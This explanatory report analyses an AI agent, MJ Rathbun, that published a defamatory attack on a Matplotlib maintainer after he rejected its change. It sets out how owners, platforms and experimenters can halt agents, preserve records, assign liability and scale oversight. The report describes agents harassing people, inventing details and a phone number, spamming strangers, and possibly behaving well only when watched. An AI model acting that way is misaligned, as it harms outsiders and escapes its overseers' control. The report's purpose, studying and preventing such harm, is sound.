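Whoever controls the machine an agent runs on can do nearly everything needed to stop it and repair the harm. Other people can do only some of it, as the software volunteer Scott Shambaugh found in February 2026, when an agent attacked him and nobody knew who owned it.

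### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project had received so many poor machine-written contributions that it began to require that a person understand each change. He explains this in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the first of four posts about the case.

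The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and used a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun. The first day of the dispute went as follows.

| Time (UTC) | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 10 February, 23:54 | Proposed a small change to make Matplotlib faster, which Shambaugh closed |
| 11 February, 05:21 | Published "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" on its blog |
| 05:23 | Posted a link in the Matplotlib discussion, accusing him of prejudice |
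| 05:38 | Published a second post about its "war" on gatekeeping |
| 06:07 to 17:28 | Proposed changes to four other projects |

The first post was about 1,100 words long. The agent had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. It wrote that he felt threatened and was protecting a "little fiefdom", and it presented invented details as fact. The second post, *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), ended with a list of next steps, including watching whether Shambaugh "doubles down" and perhaps appealing to the other maintainers.

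Shambaugh had reserved the task for beginners, and writing it up took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

The agent published an apology within the same 59-hour stretch of activity. It left the attack online and went on working.

### What the owner disclosed

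The agent's owner came forward six days after the attack, around 17 February, in an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026) reproduces Shambaugh's fourth post, which quotes the statement at length and includes the agent's full SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's persona.

The owner described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a sealed-off virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the owner's data but did not protect anyone else. The owner also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

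The owner supervised the agent very little. When the agent mentioned a comment on its work, the owner usually told it to respond without asking first. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. (One line of the statement, as reproduced, reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably a slip for "did not", since the owner denies this in the rest of the statement.) After the agent reported the angry reaction, the owner replied only that it should act more professionally.

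SOUL.md called the agent a "scientific programming God" and encouraged it to have strong opinions, to push back and never to "stand down" when it was right. Its section on rules read: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the tricks people use to get models past their safety training, and no instruction to harm anyone.

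### How far a person directed it

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person posing as an agent wrote it. He is an interested party, but he gives his evidence for each possibility, some of it stronger than the rest.

The agent researched and wrote two long posts faster than a person could, during 59 hours of continuous activity, which is good evidence that a machine produced the text. But the owner could have sent it a one-line instruction at any point in those hours, and the public record would look the same.

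The configuration file, SOUL.md, is weaker evidence. The agent had published a matching copy without the last few lines, but the owner could upload to the same blog, so the copies are not independent. The apology is also ambiguous. Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* took it as a sign that someone was monitoring the agent, while Shambaugh thought the attack staying up afterwards suggested that nobody was. The owner's account fits both readings, since someone who sends occasional short messages is monitoring the agent, but only slightly.

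On the other side, the owner is anonymous, waited six days and may have invented the whole statement. Someone also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency token an hour or two after the story spread, which could have been a motive, though Shambaugh suspects opportunists launched it. His 5% estimate for an impostor is based partly on a claim that people were behind 54% of Moltbook's activity. That figure appears to come from the study of posting times discussed earlier, whose percentages are too unreliable to use here.

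It is also unclear who wrote SOUL.md. The agent could edit the file, and the owner did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared or changed. Someone with the transcripts and dated copies of the file could answer most of these questions, but Shambaugh could see only the agent's public activity.

He argues that the agent's degree of autonomy matters little to the public, because targeted harassment now takes little effort and is hard to trace whether the agent acted on its own or on orders. But it matters a great deal for the response, because a careless owner can fix the agent's configuration, while an owner who ordered an attack could do it again with a new agent.

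### Halting the agent and revoking its credentials

Shambaugh could close the agent's proposal, and Matplotlib's rules allow the project to ban automated accounts, according to Hoodline (2026). GitHub could have suspended the account. None of this would have stopped the agent, because OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine and an account only gives it access to one website. After a suspension, requests to that site fail, but the timer still starts new sessions and the model still chooses actions. The agent may well complain elsewhere, as TomWikiAssist did after Wikipedia blocked it.

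| Who | What they can stop | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The program, its timers and the machine | Nothing, unless a copy runs elsewhere |
| Model provider | Requests from the owner's account with that provider | The agent, using another provider or a downloaded model |
| Platform operator | The account and its posts on that site | The agent and its accounts elsewhere |
| Host community | Contributions to one project or forum | The account's activity on the rest of the site |
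| Person harmed | Direct messages, by blocking the account | Everything else |

The measure in the second row would not have worked on MJ Rathbun, because its owner was already rotating providers. Shambaugh wrote more generally in his first post that no central body can shut down agents that run on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

Even an agent's owner can choose a poor way to stop it. MJ Rathbun created and managed its own scheduled reminders for almost everything, so ending one session would have stopped it only until the next reminder. A message telling it to stop would have been another written rule, which it might not have followed. Pausing the whole virtual machine is better because it stops every program at once and preserves the contents for later inspection. Deleting the machine also stops the agent but destroys the evidence.

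The owner should then revoke the agent's credentials at each service by changing passwords, cancelling API tokens and ending open sessions. This is necessary even when the agent is off, because a thief, a backup or another agent may have a copy of them. The owner therefore has to keep a list of every account, including those the agent opened itself, before anything goes wrong.

When Moltbook closed for repairs in early February 2026, it reset every agent's key, which made any stolen keys useless. The reset also worked as a crude check for abandoned agents, since an agent could return only if its owner reconnected it by hand. But it only kept agents off Moltbook. Any of them could have continued sending email or posting on other sites during the closure.

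### Preserving the records

The owner should copy the transcripts, memory, configuration files and schedule before repairing anything, and should not ask the agent to make the copies. If the agent used several models, the record must show which one produced each action. Someone should also save the public pages and record their addresses and the time.

Platforms can accidentally destroy evidence when they delete an offending account. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account of the agent crabby-rathbun as a public record. He also asked the owner to shut the agent down. The account was no longer active by the time of his fourth post, but that does not prove the owner shut the agent down. To protect both the victim and the evidence, a platform can hide the posts from the public and keep a copy for investigators.

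### Telling people and correcting the post

A person should write to whoever the agent harmed, giving a name or organisation, an account of what happened, confirmation that the agent is off, and a way to reply. One message is enough unless the recipient answers. The platform and the host community need the same information.

The apology from MJ Rathbun's owner is a poor model for repairing harm. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes it: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh had already described the harm in public, so the "if" was unnecessary, and he still did not know who the owner was.

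The agent's apology, in which it admitted that it had "crossed a line", did not repair much either, because it appeared as a separate post that anyone following a link to the attack would not see. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (the second post under that title), estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. His count is informal, but it is a strong reason to put a correction at the same address as the original post.

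Ars Technica did this after its article on the story included quotations that Shambaugh had never written. He guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot for quotes and that it invented them because his site blocks AI programs. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes, withdrew the article and published a retraction under the old headline. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the retraction among its reports.

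The owner of an agent can do the same and add a sentence identifying the false claims. The notice should be in ordinary text on the page, because Shambaugh also worried that a future employer's AI system would find the attack and treat it as true. The person harmed should have the first say on whether the original stays readable below the notice, since some people will want it removed and others, like Shambaugh, will want it kept as proof of what happened.

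### Reporting an agent and appealing a suspension

In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let anyone report content they believe is illegal, and to tell that person what the service decided. A service that removes a post or suspends an account must give the account holder its reasons. Platforms above a certain size must accept complaints about such decisions for at least six months, and cannot leave the outcome entirely to software. Whether a cruel but lawful post is removed depends on the platform's own rules.

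These procedures deal with posts and accounts, and a report about one post may not stop the agent's next one. On the report form for agents, the operator should therefore also ask whether the agent has contacted the person elsewhere and whether the person wants all contact to end. The operator can then forward the complaint to the registered owner. If the owner does not answer within a set time, the operator can suspend every agent the owner has registered.

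Appeals should come from the agent's owner, who can explain the cause and change the configuration. An agent can easily generate endless arguments, which volunteers would have to read.

People can also report cases to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, although it cannot stop an agent. It has six reports on MJ Rathbun. Nobody seems to have a good count of such cases. In November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias asked on Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by agents. Matias (2026) expected both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common.

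### Finding the cause and deciding on a return

If the owner's account is true, the attack had several possible causes. The persona file encouraged stubbornness, and its only rule on conduct was too vague to check. The owner had also asked for frequent blog posts and told the agent to handle comments on its own. An approval step before publication would have given the owner a chance to stop the post, whichever cause mattered most.

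To separate the causes, an investigator can run a copy of the agent on a machine with no internet access, give it the same rejection, and remove one element at a time. A model may act differently on each run, so one run without an attack proves little. Even 30 such runs would be consistent with a true attack rate of almost 10%.

The owner decides whether to restart the agent, but each platform and host community decides whether to readmit it. They could reasonably require:

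- an owner whose identity the operator knows;
- a technical change that would have stopped the harm, in addition to any new wording;
- a person's approval for every post that names someone;
- a review of the agent's memory, with any plans about the person harmed removed.

The last condition matters because an agent can resume an old plan from its notes. If MJ Rathbun had saved the next steps from its second post, it could have gone back to monitoring Shambaugh after a restart. If the owner ordered the harm, a ban should cover the owner and all their agents.

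### Who is liable

In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* called the question "wide open". That is still broadly true for compensation, although one excuse is disappearing.

Terms of service usually make the owner responsible for an agent's actions. GitHub's, for example, have long allowed a "machine account" if a person accepts the terms for it and is responsible for what it does. These terms let GitHub close the account, but because they are an agreement between the platform and the owner, they do not by themselves entitle someone in Shambaugh's position to damages.

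California has gone further. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, such as that the harm was unforeseeable, and the person suing must still prove the rest of the case, including a false statement of fact if the claim is for defamation. That may be difficult in Shambaugh's case, because much of the attack on him was speculation about his motives.

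In June 2026, a German court similarly held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. The same reasoning could apply to an organisation that deploys agents under its own name, but it fits a hobbyist's agent less well. In the United States, a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case is testing who is responsible for AI-generated content (Satterfield, 2026, *When AI defames, is a human to blame?*).

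Two academic proposals would make responsibility easier to assign. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who point out that courts already attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. Courts could likewise attribute an agent's conduct to its developer, deployer or user without making the agent a legal person. Gervais and Nay suggest five factors for deciding when to treat the conduct as intentional:

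- how far the agent went beyond what a person had directed;
- how persistently it pursued its goal;
- whether its designers meant people to trust it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain or reconstruct;
- where it was deployed.

MJ Rathbun would score high on at least the first two factors. Its job was to fix code, but it answered one rejection with two hostile posts. Its owner also rotated between models, which made its behaviour harder to reconstruct. However, no court has to apply these factors.

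Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how a Harvard group draws on medieval English animal law to sort AI systems by risk and by whether anyone is responsible for them. Owners are responsible for their dogs, with stricter rules for dangerous ones, while foxes have no owner to sue. The agent MJ Rathbun always had an owner, but for six days Shambaugh was effectively dealing with an ownerless agent. A claim would still have to begin by establishing the owner's name.

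### A one-page response plan

The order of the steps follows from the case. The time targets are the author's examples, and an organiser should adjust them to its staffing and the harm its agents could do.

| Step | Who acts | Target | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Person on call for the owner | 15 minutes after an urgent alert or credible complaint | No session, timer or copy is running |
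| Revoke | Same person | 1 hour | Every listed service refuses the old credentials |
| Preserve | A second person | 4 hours | Read-only copies exist of the transcripts, memory, settings and public pages |
| Tell | A named person | 24 hours | The person harmed, the platform and the host community have a contact |
| Correct | Same named person | 24 hours for a notice, 3 days for the full correction | The original address carries the correction |
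| Find the cause | Someone who did not configure the agent | 2 weeks | A written account separates what the records prove from what is a guess |
| Decide on return | Owner, then each platform and host community | After the cause is known | The conditions are in place; a person approves every post for the first 30 days |

Stopping an agent within fifteen minutes is demanding. But if MJ Rathbun's owner had received an alert when the attack went online at 05:21 and stopped the agent by 05:36, it would not have published the second post or made any of the four proposals to other projects.

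If nobody can find the agent's owner, the platform operator has to start with what it can do itself. It could hide the post and suspend the account within an hour of confirming a serious report, keep copies of both, and give the owner seven days to reply. These time limits are also only examples.

An organiser can rehearse the first two steps by halting an agent that has done nothing wrong, revoking its credentials and timing both. The rehearsal will also show whether the list of accounts is complete.

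## How much to constrain an open experiment

Guardrails take staff time and limit what an organiser can learn about how agents behave, because an agent that a person keeps correcting may behave differently from one left alone. AI Village's organisers and their critics disagree about how much evidence to give up to protect people outside the experiment.

### The case for letting agents choose

AI Village's organisers want to see what agents do with an open-ended goal when nobody tells them how to pursue it. In the project's first months, any viewer could write in the agents' group chat. Binksmith recalls that viewers helped stuck agents, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them. The organisers later closed the chat to people so they could be fairly confident that the agents' strategies were their own. They often don't intervene even when agents stray far from the goal, because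 they want to see what happens.

The agents have real accounts for a similar reason. In his reply to Willison, Binksmith explained that the team wanted to know how well agents could run a shop or organise an event, which requires some way of reaching the outside world.

In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky calls the results "existence proofs". For example, agents brought 23 people to an event in a park and recruited 39 participants for an experiment they designed. This shows that agents can do such things, but not how often they would succeed. The Village also has only one copy of each model, with one memory, so Tekofsky cannot tell whether a habit comes from the model or from that copy's history.

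Live tests can also show how institutions respond. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's review form, and the app had a sound switch that did nothing, yet Apple approved it. A mock-up of the form might have exposed the invented number, but it could not have shown whether Apple would approve the app.

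The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave AI Village $100,000, argues that the project helps the public understand AI. He compares it to pictures made from the same prompt by successive versions of an image generator, which convey progress better than a table of scores. He hopes that people outside the AI companies will push for more caution once they see what agents can do. Kokotajlo is not a neutral judge, because he suggested the project to Sage in 2024. He admits that the findings could help companies build more capable agents sooner, and that viewers might find the agents too endearing to worry about.

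His argument supports long, unscripted runs and open publication, but it does not require agents to write to strangers without review. A draft that a reviewer blocked still shows what the agent meant to do. The Christmas email to Rob Pike drew more public attention than a blocked draft would have, but Pike had not agreed to take part in the experiment.

### The objection on behalf of outsiders

Willison's main objection to the emails was that the organisers let agents take up strangers' time without a person deciding that it was worthwhile. He expects agents to make mistakes, and was less concerned about the emails' accuracy. The organisers got the findings, but some of the burden fell on people who had nothing to do with the experiment.

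Willison later made the same objection to an experiment at a café in Stockholm. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that the start-up Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, in charge of hiring and stock, while people make the coffee. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. After a mistake, Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel an order. Willison wrote that such experiments "steal time from people" and that operators should stay in the loop for outbound actions that affect others.

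Andon Labs pays for the unwanted eggs, so it can reasonably let Mona waste a fixed budget and see what it learns. But suppliers have to deal with the emergency emails, so a person should check those before they go out.

Binksmith thought the Christmas emails wasted very little time, and for a single experiment he is probably right. Even if all 157 acts of kindness had been emails that each took two minutes to deal with, they would have taken about five hours in total. But people receive messages from many experiments, and agents seem to pick well-known people whose addresses are easy to find. If 500 experiments each sent one such email to the same programmer, that person would lose almost 17 hours.

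This has already begun on a small scale. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduces two unsolicited emails from agents. One agent wrote that it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, under three rules that covered identity, forgery and claiming to be human, but not contacting strangers.

The organisers of AI Village have since moved towards Willison's position. Binksmith conceded that they should probably have changed the prompt sooner, when agents began emailing organisations about poverty. They later required approval before agents contact people, and kept that rule after doubling AI Village's running time to eight hours a day. Earlier in 2025, they had also stopped agents that were running an experiment from unintentionally misleading its participants about payment and ethics approval.

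Both sides therefore accept that some actions need a check. They still disagree about how many, and about whether to add a check before anyone has complained. Tekofsky writes that the organisers could have foreseen all of the 2025 incidents, though not how severe each would be. That is a good reason to start with a check on outside contact and relax it later.

### What an approval step hides

If a reviewer had stopped the email to Pike, the organisers would still have had the draft and the transcript, and would have lost only Pike's reaction. They did learn something from the reactions, which Binksmith admitted were more negative than the team had predicted. But they could have learned much of this by asking a few programmers whether they would like to receive such an email.

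Steering an agent usually loses more evidence about its behaviour than requiring approval for its messages, because steering changes what the agent tries to do, while an approval step leaves its first proposal intact. Later proposals are less reliable evidence, since the agent may learn what the reviewer likes. An organiser can reduce this effect by having the software answer every request with "queued for review" and report the decisions once a day.

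Approval also makes it hard to estimate how well the agent would do without it. Suppose an agent proposes 100 messages, a reviewer approves 30, and 9 of those get a welcoming reply. The success rate for approved messages is 30%. If all 100 had been sent, the rate could have been anywhere from 9%, if every refused message had failed, to 79%, if every one had succeeded. A sensible reviewer probably refused the worse messages, but organisers can't confirm that from the replies alone.

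Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, describe a way to measure the effect of the check itself. Each time an agent proposes an action, the software chooses at random whether to have it reviewed. If the chance is always one-half, a simple estimate is

effect of review = average result with review − average result without review

The result is measured at the end of the task, so it includes any later effects of the review. In a simulated customer-service test, review made success more likely for several kinds of order. In another test, the effect varied with the agent and the ability the task required. An organiser could use such results to drop the reviews that achieve little and keep the rest.

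This method requires some actions to go ahead without review, so it is unsuitable for messages to strangers. It also assumes that one run does not affect another, which would be false if agents from different runs shared a chat. Detecting changes in rare harms takes a lot of data. An organiser would need roughly 600 messages with review and 600 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complaints from 5% to 2% of messages.

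### Why the charity totals do not measure the cost of restrictions

AI Village's agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 and $510 in 2026. A rule against contacting strangers applied only in the second year, but a lot else had changed too, so the rule may not be why they raised less.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Could viewers join the agents' chat? | Yes | No |
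| Rule against cold contact | No | Yes |
| Novelty | First fundraiser of its kind | Agents already in everyday use |
| Twitter followers of the main account | Hundreds | About 10 |

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes most of the fall in donations to viewers, who had been the main donors in 2025 but were less excited the second time. Viewers could no longer talk to the agents or help them. The agents had also just spent a week meeting other AIs, and they aimed most of their 2026 promotion at AIs instead of people.

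The agents may still have raised less money because of the rule. Kozobarich reports that the rule and the agents' reluctance to open social media accounts both made outreach harder. But she also thinks they put too much effort into proving that the donation links were genuine and too little into finding donors. Being free to email strangers doesn't guarantee results either. The agents could do so in October 2025, when they wrote to more than 50 charities, and AI Digest's machine-written summary records no real-world impact.

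The totals are also small enough for chance to matter. The donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), listed 16 supporters when the total was $505, so one more gift of $500 would have nearly doubled it. To measure the rule's effect, the organisers would have to run several similar groups of agents at the same time and choose at random which groups had to follow it.

Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, correctly called the 2025 donation total a modest return on the cost of building and running the models. But the project's purpose is to observe agents, so donations are a poor measure of it.

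### Five middle courses

Organisers have several options between leaving agents free and approving everything they do.

| Option | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated platform | How behaviour changes when the organiser changes one rule or model | How real people would respond |
| Agent-only space | How agents influence each other in large numbers | Whether people would value the results |
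| Volunteers who have agreed to be contacted | Real reactions and complaints | How people who would never sign up would react |
| Approval for first contact only | Whom agents choose, and how they handle a conversation | How people would have answered the refused messages |
| Limits that loosen with a clean record | Whether good behaviour lasts as checks become rarer | Rare faults, and behaviour in unfamiliar situations |

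**Simulated platforms** are best for comparing rules. In TerraLingua, a simulated world described by Kozobarich, researchers encouraged one group of agents to be more creative. The agents made more things but spent less effort on gathering resources, and their society became less stable. A single run can still be misleading. *ASIWorld* (2026), which puts agents in a survival game, notes that an agent that builds a 37-piece shelter may have less time to explore dungeons. It therefore recommends repeated runs from the same starting world.

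Agents in open experiments, like those in staged tests, may behave differently if they suspect they are in a simulation, and they can mistake the real world for one. On 31 December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro referred to the date "in this simulation", even though it was working in AI Village with real internet access.

Agent-only spaces let organisers study large groups of agents without having the agents write to people. Clark described Moltbook in *Import AI 443* as the first agent community to combine scale with the messiness of the real world. But agents do not always stay in such spaces. AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026) reports that when the agents received this goal in March, they opened more than 20 outreach issues on other projects' GitHub pages in the first half hour, though they later found that some issues they had reported did not exist. People usually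 have to read and close outreach issues.

An agent can also overwhelm a space meant for agents. On ClawPrint, a blogging platform with 37 writers, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments, according to Tekofsky. An organiser therefore still needs to cap posting and block sites outside the agreed space.

**Volunteers** provide real reactions without surprising anyone. AI Digest reports that after complaints about their Christmas emails, the Village's agents began building a prototype opt-in platform for acts of kindness. The main weakness of using volunteers is that people who sign up probably like AI more than most people do. If many volunteers complain, strangers would probably complain more, but volunteers' satisfaction is weak evidence that strangers would be satisfied.

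**Approval for first contact only** is closest to AI Village's current practice. It protects people from unwanted introductions and still lets the organiser study how agents handle a real exchange. But a harmless introduction can lead to a bad conversation, so someone should read a sample of the later replies.

**Loosening limits** requires the organiser to define a clean record. As with random samples, an agent that has written *n* messages without a fault could still have a fault rate of about 3/*n*. If it then sends *m* messages without review, the organiser should allow for up to 3*m*/*n* faults on average. To keep this figure at or below one, *m* should be at most a third of *n*. After 90 clean messages, for example, the agent could send 30 before the next review.

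The organiser should judge the agent's unedited drafts, because corrected messages mostly reflect the reviewer's skill. The count should start again after a change of model, task or audience. An agent may behave well only while it expects to be checked, so random checks should continue at every stage.

### A community newsletter run by agents

Suppose an organiser wants three agents to run a weekly newsletter for a small town. The agents would look for events, question local groups, write articles and recruit readers. AI agents have already done parts of this. In August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed an eight-article newsletter about AI, and later that year Claude Opus 4.5 gained 98 Substack subscribers in a week.

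The organiser could first run the newsletter 20 times in an invented town where another model plays the residents. It could set a target for new readers in half the runs, and count invented quotations and attempts to email residents in all of them. If the target led to many more of either, the organiser could remove it before any real person saw an issue. The simulation could not show whether real people would want to read the newsletter.

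This organiser could reasonably skip publishing on an agent-only site. Other agents could test whether the writers repeat false claims, but their comments would be almost no help in learning what the town needs.

Next, the organiser could invite 100 residents to subscribe and ask ten local groups whether the agents may question them. The organiser would learn which articles people open, what they correct and when they unsubscribe. However, the readers' consent does not cover the people in the articles, so a human should approve every item that names a resident.

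First-contact approval is useful when the agents want to write to someone new, such as a baker. A reviewer would see the proposed questions and the reason for choosing that bakery. If the baker replied, the agents could continue under a cap of perhaps three messages, and the software would end all contact if the baker asked. The agents should not email residents to recruit them. The organiser could instead ask a local forum's moderators for permission to post a sign-up link.

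Suppose reviewers have found no serious errors in the 120 drafts from ten 12-item issues. The error rate could still be as high as 2.5%. At that rate, about one issue in four would contain a serious error (1 − 0.975¹² ≈ 26%). The organiser might accept this risk for event listings and send a correction when needed. Under the one-third limit, the agents could publish up to 40 listings, or just over three issues' worth, before the next full review. Items about named residents would still need approval, because a correction may never reach everyone who read a false accusation.

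The organiser could also apply the method from Sawarni and colleagues to the listings by reviewing a random half and comparing the number of corrections in each half. The organiser would never learn how residents react to uninvited emails from agents. If that matters, it could show volunteers sample emails and ask how they would feel about receiving them.

### Matching the constraint to the possible harm

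Like most open experiments, the newsletter needs different limits for different actions. An organiser can choose each limit by asking who would be harmed, whether the harm could be undone and how many people it would affect.

| Who bears the harm | How serious it could be | Suitable constraint | Newsletter example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organiser | Any loss within a fixed budget | Leave the agent free and keep a record | Hours wasted on a poor layout |
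| People who agreed to take part | Easy to undo and limited to a few people | Cap the action and check a sample | A wrong time for a small club meeting |
| People who agreed to take part | Hard to undo or affects many people | Approve each action | An appeal for money to every subscriber |
| Outsiders | Easy to undo and limited to a few people | Approve first contact | A question to a baker |
| Outsiders | Hard to undo or affects many people | Block the action, or approve it each time if the organiser can justify it | An accusation against a resident |

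The organiser should count everyone affected by any of its agents over the whole experiment. Agents given the goal of doing as many kind acts as possible affect many strangers, even if each thank-you email affects only one. When it is unclear whether someone has agreed or whether a harm can be undone, the organiser should apply the stricter row. Secret persuasion, as in the Zurich experiment, belongs in the last row, and the organiser's own approval would not be enough to justify it.

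Valuable research can justify finding more volunteers or running more simulations, but it does not entitle an organiser to unlimited amounts of other people's time. Small burdens on outsiders can still be reasonable. Kapoor and colleagues gave their agent wide freedom on an isolated machine and held two dry runs that stopped before submission, to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. They then submitted one app and required a person's approval before its release. Apple had only one extra app to review, but the same experiment with hundreds of apps would have needed Apple's agreement first.
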